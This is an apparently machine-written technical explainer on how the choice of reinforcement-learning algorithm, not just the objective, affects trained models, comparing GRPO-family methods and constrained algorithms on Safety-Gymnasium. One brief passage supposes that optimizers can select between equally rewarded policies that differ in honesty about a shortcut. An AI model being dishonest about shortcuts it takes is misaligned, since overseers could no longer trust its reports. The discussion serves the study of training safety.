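# How the Choice of Optimizer, Not Only the Objective, Shapes the Safety of Trained Models

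## Background: what a training algorithm adds to its objective

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a scorer rates what it did, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies that build large language models rely on it in the later stages of training. The model writes responses to prompts, and the scorer is either a second model trained to predict what human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). Where safety is a concern, developers often add a second score for harm and try to keep it below a limit.

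A training algorithm converts scores into new values for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Many algorithms can do this, and they differ in how they determine whether a score was better than expected and in how much they can change the model at once. Two runs with the same scores and the same limit on harm can therefore produce models that behave differently. How often this happens, and how much it matters for safety, are empirical questions, but understanding the evidence requires some of the mathematics behind these algorithms.

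### Objective, algorithm and weight-update rule

The objective is what developers want training to maximize or keep within limits: the rewards, the costs, their weights and any constraints. The optimizer is everything used to pursue the objective, and it has two layers. The algorithm turns sampled behavior and its scores into a gradient, the direction in parameter space that should raise the objective fastest. The weight-update rule then uses the gradient to change the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the recent size of that parameter's gradients.

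*DAPO* (2025) gives a real example of each layer. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, on mathematics problems. The core of their objective was a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Their algorithm, also called DAPO, is related to several described below. Their weight-update rule was AdamW, a variant of Adam. They could have changed any one of the three without changing the other two.

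*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made nearly the same distinction. It wrote the gradient of many training methods in one form with three components: a data source, a reward function, and an algorithm that converts rewards into a "gradient coefficient", which sets how strongly to reinforce or penalize each token (a word or piece of a word). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) have since put many methods into that form in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

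Many runs include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a deduction that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is part of the objective because it changes which policy is best, although papers tend to list it as a feature of the algorithm. Two runs with the same reward but different KL penalties therefore have different objectives.

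### The policy gradient

Call the model in training the policy, $\pi_\theta$. With parameters $\theta$, it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In the simplest case the objective is the average reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change when the parameters do. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

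$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. A trainer can estimate it without knowing how the scorer works. The trainer samples some responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make each response more likely in proportion to its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the version for tasks with many steps, where the environment's transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$ either.

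The estimate is noisy. If a grader gives every response between 8 and 10 points, every sampled response gets a large push upward, and the better ones stand out only by a small difference between large pushes. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, roughly the score one expected, from each reward. On average the subtraction costs nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

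Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero. The proof works only if the baseline $b$ can come outside the sum over $y$. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) states the exact condition: given the prompt, the baseline must be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. A baseline that breaks this rule can bias the gradient, so that even an average over infinitely many samples would point in the wrong direction.

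The advantage, $A$, is the reward minus the baseline. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

### Five estimates of the advantage

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest policy gradient algorithm. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) uses it with a running average of all past rewards as the baseline. The gradient stays unbiased because this average does not depend on the current response. But the average also does not account for the prompt, so an easy question produces positive advantages almost regardless of what the model writes.

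REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. This baseline reflects the prompt's difficulty, and it satisfies the independence condition because it excludes the response being scored.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from the prompt and the response so far. The prediction $V(s_t)$ supplies a separate baseline at each token $t$, where REINFORCE and RLOO, in the versions above, give every token of a response the same advantage. PPO usually combines the critic's predictions through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, the critic's error at one step is $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and without discounting the advantage is

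$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda_{\text{GAE}}^{\,l}\;\delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$, so a poor critic adds noise but no bias. Below 1, the critic's predictions replace part of the actual reward, which reduces noise but allows the critic's errors to bias the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues tried values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 in RLHF training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ decreased. They argue that a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so variance is a smaller problem than in the robotics and game tasks for which researchers developed PPO. PPO with a critic and GRPO without one balance bias and variance differently, which also matters for estimates of cost.

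*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and scores each response against its group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, $\mu$, from the response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. These two operations make up group normalization. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing the division and named the resulting method Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

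| Algorithm | Advantage of response $i$ | Source of the baseline | Unbiased, clipping aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $R_i-b$ | Running average of past rewards | Yes |
| RLOO | $R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$ | The other responses to the prompt | Yes |
| PPO, $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=1$, reward only at the end | $R_i-V(s_t)$ | Critic | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | $R_i-\mu$ | Mean of the whole group | Up to a constant factor |
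| GRPO | $(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$ | Mean of the whole group, then division | No |

The verdicts in the last column for PPO, RLOO and both forms of GRPO agree with those of Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Dr. GRPO is the odd case. Its baseline includes the response's own reward and so breaks the independence condition, yet the damage is trivial. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short proof: since $\mu$ is a weighted average of $R_i$ and the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$,

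$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so a slightly larger learning rate offsets the change. Adam cancels a constant factor with almost no adjustment to the learning rate, because the divisor in its update shrinks along with the gradient.

Dividing by $\sigma$ does change the objective, because $\sigma$ varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, show that with large groups GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than the average of $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as one that it solves half the time. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Lambert is less sure that removing it is an improvement,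 since the model may learn most from prompts where only one or two attempts succeed. Both views can be right, because GRPO optimizes a different objective from the average reward that the developer specified, and in some settings the developer may prefer that objective.

Dr. GRPO also removes the step in which GRPO divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response, which makes each token of a long response count for less. Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's published formula does not. The name of an algorithm in a paper is therefore weak evidence of what the code did.

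### One group of four responses

Suppose a model answers one question four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three responses from each response's reward. That average is 0 for the correct response, so its advantage is 1. It is 1/3 for each wrong response, so their advantages are −1/3. Dr. GRPO instead subtracts the group mean, which is 1/4. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34}\approx 0.433$ when computed with a divisor of $G$ (0.5 with $G-1$).

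| Algorithm | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.000 | −0.333 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| GRPO | 1.732 | −0.577 |

The rows are multiples of one another, so on a single prompt the three algorithms step in the same direction and differ only in the length of the step. The difference matters more when a batch holds several prompts, because the algorithms then weight the prompts differently. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update on a prompt equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. For Dr. GRPO the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. Under GRPO, the prompt above therefore gets 87% as much weight as a prompt where two of four answers are correct, and under Dr. GRPO it gets 75% as much. The gap widens on harder prompts, and at a 5% success rate with large groups the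 figures are 44% and 19%.

Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes the scale of the scores. If the rewards become 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, GRPO's advantages are still 1.732 and −0.577, while RLOO's shrink a hundredfold. A difference that small might be noise in a learned reward model. Because the scale is lost, it matters whether the reward and the cost share a denominator in a run that has both.

If all four responses score the same, every advantage in the table becomes zero and the prompt has no effect on training. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. With REINFORCE and PPO, groups with identical scores can still affect training. For example, if the running average is 0.6 and all four answers are correct, REINFORCE gives each answer an advantage of 0.4 and makes it even more likely.

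### Clipping, and what DAPO changes

Generating responses is expensive, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of new to old probability for each token, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and maximizes the average of a clipped quantity:

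$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, typically 0.8 and 1.2. Taking the smaller of the two terms makes the limit one-sided. If the advantage is positive and the token has already become more than 20% likelier, the expression becomes constant and the token contributes no gradient. The same happens when the advantage is negative and the token has already become more than 20% less likely. In all other cases the ordinary policy gradient applies, including when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. GRPO uses the same expression with its own advantages.

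Clipping biases the gradient in principle, since it discards some updates and keeps others, but the size of the effect depends on the run. On the first step after sampling, every probability ratio equals 1, so none reaches the clipping limit. The GRPO training in *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch, so clipping had no effect there. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average in their RLHF runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

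The limit mattered in the DAPO run, which took 16 steps per batch. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.012 before the objective goes flat. A token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* reports that, as a result, the responses in a group became nearly identical early in training. Its remedy, "Clip-Higher", raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

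DAPO makes three more changes to GRPO. It discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples replacements until the batch is full. It averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so that tokens in long responses no longer count for less. It also penalizes overlong responses, with a penalty that grows as a response approaches the maximum length. DAPO keeps the division by $\sigma$ and drops the KL penalty.

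Adding these pieces one at a time raised the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30 to 50. Ignoring cut-off responses brought it to 36, the higher clip to 38, the length penalty to 41, the token-level average to 42, and replacing uninformative prompts to 50. The size of each gain may depend on the order of the additions. The length penalty also changes the reward, and removing the KL penalty changes the objective too, so comparing GRPO with DAPO tests the algorithm alone only if the experimenter holds those two parts fixed.

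### Maximizing reward under a cost limit

Safety often enters the objective as a constraint. Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the expected reward, $J_C(\theta)$ the expected cost (for instance, the share of responses that a classifier marks as harmful), and $d$ the limit. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d$$

Gradient methods cannot handle the inequality directly. The usual approach replaces it with a price on cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, and forms the Lagrangian

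$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big)$$

The trainer raises $L$ by adjusting $\theta$ and lowers it by adjusting $\lambda$, in alternation. For the policy, this means following the gradient of $J_R-\lambda J_C$, and an implementation can do so by using the combined advantage $A_R-\lambda A_C$ in any of the algorithms above. For the multiplier, with step size $\eta$ and a measured cost $\hat J_C$, it means

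$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 10% harmful responses, the step size is 5 and the multiplier starts at 1. If the model currently produces 14%, the multiplier rises to 1.2, which increases the penalty for harmful responses. If the next measurement is 8%, the multiplier falls to 1.1. The process can settle only where the measured rate equals the limit, or where the rate is below the limit and the multiplier is zero.

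This feedback protects the average cost from some flaws in the algorithm. If the policy's gradient understates the cost, the average cost stays above the limit and the multiplier rises until it compensates, provided that the run is long enough and does not oscillate. The flaw then has other effects, perhaps lower reward at the same average cost, or harm concentrated on a few kinds of prompt. The protection fails if $\hat J_C$ itself is wrong, because the multiplier then brings the incorrect estimate to the limit instead of the true average cost.

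### Three routes from algorithm to behavior

**The first route is a biased gradient, which changes where training converges.** Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of question apart and has two methods of answering. Method $a$ solves every question of kind A and none of kind B. Method $b$ solves 60% of kind B and none of kind A. Two-thirds of the questions are of kind B. If the model uses method $a$ with probability $q$, its average success is $q/3+0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0$, where it solves 40% of the questions. RLOO and Dr. GRPO push the model toward that point. GRPO with large groups instead pushes it to maximize the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the probability of solving a given question. That average peaks at $q=2/9$, where average success is 38.5%.

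Longer training does not help, because it only brings the policy closer to 2/9. The policy at 2/9 is not obviously worse, since it answers some questions of kind A where the other policy answers none, but it optimizes an objective that nobody wrote down. Bereket and Leskovec found a real case with more serious consequences, in which GRPO drove a model's probability forecasts to extremes while PPO and RLOO kept them accurate.

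**The second route is that variance and step limits decide which point training reaches in finite time.** Two algorithms may eventually converge to the same point but be at different points when the developer stops the run. A behavior that the reward favors can therefore remain rare because the run ended. For example, suppose that each batch raises the probability of a rare but well-rewarded token by as much as the clip limit allows. Starting from 0.01, ten batches bring the token to about 0.06 with an upper limit of 0.2, and to about 0.12 with DAPO's 0.28.

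Variance works through the make-up of the batch. If a trainer can afford $B$ responses in total and draws $m$ for each prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the gradient estimate is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ measures variation among responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ variation between prompts. Drawing more responses per prompt gives GRPO and RLOO a better baseline but leaves fewer distinct prompts, and the second term grows. The researchers checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with the quality of the baseline fixed: eight responses per prompt gave consistently noisier gradients than one, most of all when the prompts mixed several domains.

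Differences of this kind may also be too small to detect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes four variants of GRPO, each with one change, tested on a one-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems with 80 training steps and two random seeds each. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for the standard version. It therefore led by 0.003 and 0.018, while its own two seeds differed by 0.015. No other variant beat the standard run on both seeds. These results are a reason for caution about predicting behavior from formulas, but they have little bearing on route one because no variant had converged after 80 steps.

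**The third route is that the algorithm selects among policies that score equally.** Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B both earn a reward of 1, C earns 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Any policy that never gives answer C is optimal, so the objective does not favor A or B over the other. Suppose also that the model has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Exact gradient ascent then changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage, which is $0.3\times0.6=0.18$ for A and $0.1\times0.6=0.06$ for B. A's lead grows at every step, and in the limit B disappears. A different update, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward and then rescales, keeps the ratio of A to B at three to one. Neither procedure is biased and both reach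 a perfect score, but if A and B differ in something the reward does not measure, such as honesty about a shortcut, the two trained models differ in it too.

Response length is the closest thing to a documented example. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward that checked only the final answer, so length itself earned nothing. But GRPO divides by length, so each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a 100-token wrong answer. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, they did not keep growing in this way, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter. Because division by length also biases the gradient, this example partly belongs to route one.

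A KL penalty breaks such ties. Wang and colleagues show that at the optimum of the penalized objective, each response has a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A and B have equal rewards, so if the reference model is the starting model, they would stay at three to one under any optimizer that reached the optimum. Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty because they reasoned that a checkable reward, unlike a learned one, stays accurate when the model moves away from its starting point. *DAPO* dropped it on the grounds that a model that learns to reason at length can end up far from where it began, which makes the restriction unnecessary. Without the penalty, the objective no longer determines how ties are resolved, so the result depends on the optimizer.

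## Safety-Gymnasium: one cost limit, many algorithms

Simulated robots are useful for studying such effects because researchers can fix the reward, the cost and the limit, and change only the algorithm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of tasks made for this purpose. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for keeping the safety cost separate from the task reward. If a designer instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, a penalty that is too small produces unsafe behavior, one that is too large may prevent any learning, and nobody can tell before training whether a given penalty is too small or too large.

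*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite and added robots and tasks. The robots range from a simple Point and a Car to a four-legged Ant. The Goal and Circle tasks test navigation, with layouts that change at random between episodes. In the Goal tasks, a robot earns reward by reaching a series of target positions and incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward by moving around a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a permitted zone. In the velocity tasks, a walking or swimming robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit. All tasks have the same cost limit, an average of 25 per episode.

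### Four ways to enforce the same limit

Ji and colleagues also published code for 16 algorithms. Four of them are enough to separate the choice of how to update the policy from the choice of how to update the penalty weight on cost.

| Algorithm | Policy update | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | PPO's clipped objective | Carried over and adjusted after each batch |
| PID Lagrangian | PPO's clipped objective | Set by a feedback controller |
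| TRPO-Lagrangian | Trust region | Carried over and adjusted after each batch |
| CPO | Trust region | Solved from scratch at each update |

PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with the running multiplier from the background section, except that Ji and colleagues updated the multiplier with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.035. Because Adam divides out the size of the gradient, the multiplier rises by roughly 0.035 per update during a steady violation, whatever the violation's size. It takes about 29 such updates to rise from its starting value of 0.001 to 1.

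TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same multiplier rule but replaces PPO with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO searches for the best update that keeps the average KL divergence from the current policy below a bound, here 0.01, whereas PPO clips individual probability ratios.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) puts the cost limit inside that step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, defined the update from the current policy $\pi_k$ as

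$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[A_R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C]\le d,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le \delta_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards and costs count for less. The left side of the first constraint is an estimate of the new policy's cost, based on data that the old policy collected. Solving the problem yields a multiplier, which CPO uses once and discards. If no policy inside the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

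CPO has a guarantee that the Lagrangian methods lack, but the guaranteed bound is loose at the benchmark's settings. The new policy's discounted cost can exceed the limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta_{\text{KL}}}\,\gamma\,a_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $a_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta_{\text{KL}}=0.01$, this equals $1{,}400\,a_C$, so even an $a_C$ of 0.02 would allow an excess of 28, which is more than the limit itself.

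The PID Lagrangian keeps PPO's policy update and changes the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. They added a term for the current violation and a term for its latest change, giving a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. With $e_k$ as the measured cost minus the limit after batch $k$, its basic form is

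$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big)$$

In the background section's example, the ordinary multiplier went from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.1. Adding a proportional term with a gain of 5 would take it to 1.4 and then 1.0, so the multiplier rises more after a violation and falls back sooner.

According to the published settings, PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian differ only in the multiplier, so comparing them isolates its effect. The comparison between TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO is nearly as clean, since both use the same trust region. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian share a multiplier rule but differ in both critic training and the policy update, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a rival benchmark, avoids this problem by building every safety method on TRPO.

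### Navigation and velocity results

Each cell below gives reward, then cost. Ji and colleagues divided the reward by the reward of ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, and divided the cost by the limit, so a cost above 1.00 exceeds the limit.

| Task | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.00 / 2.38 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.03 / 2.47 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
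| PointGoal1 | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.31 / 1.05 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| CarCircle1 | 1.00 / 8.42 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 1.61 / 1.79 | 1.69 / 2.77 | 1.67 / 3.13 |
| AntVel | 1.00 / 38.33 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| HumanoidVel | 1.00 / 38.42 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.71 / 0.01 |
| SwimmerVel | 1.00 / 6.61 | 0.57 / 1.11 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.82 |
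| Navigation tasks over the limit | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Velocity tasks over the limit | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

In CarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost far below the limit but gave up more than half of the reward. TRPO-Lagrangian earned almost twice as much reward and slightly exceeded the limit. CPO had a lower reward and a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, so the difference between them isn't a tradeoff between safety and reward. The PID run earned almost no reward and had a higher cost than the robot that ignored the limit.

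These results don't establish a general ranking of the algorithms. In PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit by half, while TRPO-Lagrangian met it. Oddly, three of the constrained algorithms in CarCircle1 earned over 60% more reward than unconstrained PPO. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so PPO must have finished well short of it, unless the runs differed in some way that Ji and colleagues did not report. If PPO did fall short, the gap is an effect of finite training time, which is route two from the background section.

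Ji and colleagues concluded that the algorithms perform differently in the navigation tasks, which involve more randomness, and almost identically in the velocity tasks, where all of them meet the limit. The results support the conclusion about navigation well. These four algorithms broke the limit in 41 of 80 navigation results, compared with 3 of 24 velocity results.

The second half of the description fits AntVel but not SwimmerVel, where rewards ran from 0.51 to 0.91 and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by 11%. HumanoidVel shows most clearly how a developer who compared only rewards could miss a large difference in cost. All four algorithms earned between 0.71 and 0.73, but PID Lagrangian and CPO incurred almost no cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.38 times the limit.

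The table also conflicts with Ji and colleagues' assessment of PID control. They concluded from the costs recorded during training that it reduced oscillation and kept the robot out of the most unsafe range more often than PPO-Lagrangian did. But in the navigation results above, PID control broke the limit in 11 tasks and PPO-Lagrangian in 6, so smoother training did not reliably produce a safer robot at the end.

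### One algorithm in three codebases

To check their code, Ji and colleagues ran some of the same algorithms from other public libraries. One was Safety Starter Agents, OpenAI's code for Safety Gym, and another was an independent library called RL-Safety-Algorithms. These are the costs in four navigation tasks, again as multiples of the limit:

| Task | CPO: Ji and colleagues | CPO: OpenAI | CPO: RL-Safety-Algorithms | TRPO-Lagrangian, same order |
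|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 1.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.08, 0.78, 0.63 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 1.09, 1.04, 0.91 |
| PointButton1 | 1.61 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.29, 0.92, 0.87 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.72 |

The choice of codebase can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In CarGoal1, CPO's cost varied by 1.24 between codebases, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian differed by only 0.54 within Ji and colleagues' code. FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, had a cost of 1.21 in CarButton1 with Ji and colleagues' code and 6.02 with its inventors' code. TRPO-Lagrangian's high cost in HumanoidVel also depends on the codebase. With RL-Safety-Algorithms, its cost was 0.79 instead of 2.38, and its reward was nearly the same, at 0.71.

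CPO did consistently have a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, in all twelve comparisons across these tasks and codebases. Both algorithms use a trust region, so the difference probably comes from how they enforce the limit. CPO makes a new prediction of the next policy's cost at every update, and if that prediction is too low, the policy exceeds the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's running multiplier eventually corrects such errors. But across all 20 navigation tasks in Ji and colleagues' code, CPO had the higher cost in 11 and the lower cost in 8, and most of those 8 involved the more complex robots.

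The statistical basis for all these figures is thin. Ji and colleagues describe the codebase comparison as ten evaluation runs "over 3 seeds" and the main results as covering "multiple random seeds", and they give averages without any measure of spread. TRPO-Lagrangian's 1.09 in CarGoal1 corresponds to a cost of 27.3 against a limit of 25, and readers can't tell from the table whether other seeds would have put it below the limit. The larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance, especially where they recur across codebases.

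Averages also don't show how bad the worst episodes were. *Safety-Gymnasium* gives no percentiles, but *Saute RL* (2022) does for a similar Car Goal task. There, PID Lagrangian had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83 against 64. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the two methods overall, even after considerable tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* ran each algorithm with one group of settings, and it warns that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to those settings. Each row in its table therefore compares the algorithms as they were coded and configured for that benchmark.

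### From the first CPO results to SteinGate

Earlier results favored CPO. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared it on simulated robots with a method that used an ordinary running multiplier. Both methods had the same trust region, and the tests used five or ten seeds. CPO held the cost near the limit throughout training, whereas the other method often overshot. With a simulated Ant, the other method met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could.

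Two years later, Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods, which they called surprising. CPO's earlier results did not carry over to the new suite of tasks, even though Achiam, one of its inventors, worked on both studies. The 2023 figures for Point and Car robots are consistent with that finding.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a more recent comparison with more seeds. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with six seeds on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the cost limit at 25. Their own method, SteinGate, runs on top of CPO. After each batch, it compares the distribution of episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the two are close enough, the next update optimizes only for reward; otherwise, it optimizes only for lower cost. Because the method never adds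 reward and cost together, it needs no weight on cost.

| Task | Episodes within the limit: CPO | SteinGate | Average reward in those episodes: CPO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% | 98.7% | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7% | 99.8% | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% | 99.2% | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% | 99.7% | 18.2 | 16.8 |

These percentages cover the last fifth of training. Safety improves a lot, but reward falls by almost half in the Goal tasks and by less than a tenth in the Circle tasks. SteinGate changes the objective as well as the algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. CPO tries to keep the average cost at or below 25, and a policy that averages exactly 25 will still exceed it in many episodes. SteinGate aims to make such episodes rare, and the table measures how often they occur.

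Chemingui and colleagues also varied the underlying algorithm by running Sauté and Simmer, two methods that include the remaining cost budget in what the robot observes, on both PPO and TRPO. The PPO versions still often exceeded the limit, but by less than the Lagrangian baselines did. CPO and two relatives, which the paper describes as sharing one trust-region method, also behaved quite differently from SteinGate. Chemingui and colleagues concluded that the safety mechanism explains SteinGate's advantage more than the underlying algorithm does. Their evidence is training curves, and they ran the baselines on default settings without tuning. It also fits poorly with the 2023 results. Chemingui and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit, whereas in Ji and colleagues' table it met the limit in 14 of 20 navigation tasks.

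### Why the cost swings around the limit

An ordinary multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below. The multiplier then falls as long as the cost stays below the limit, and the cycle repeats.

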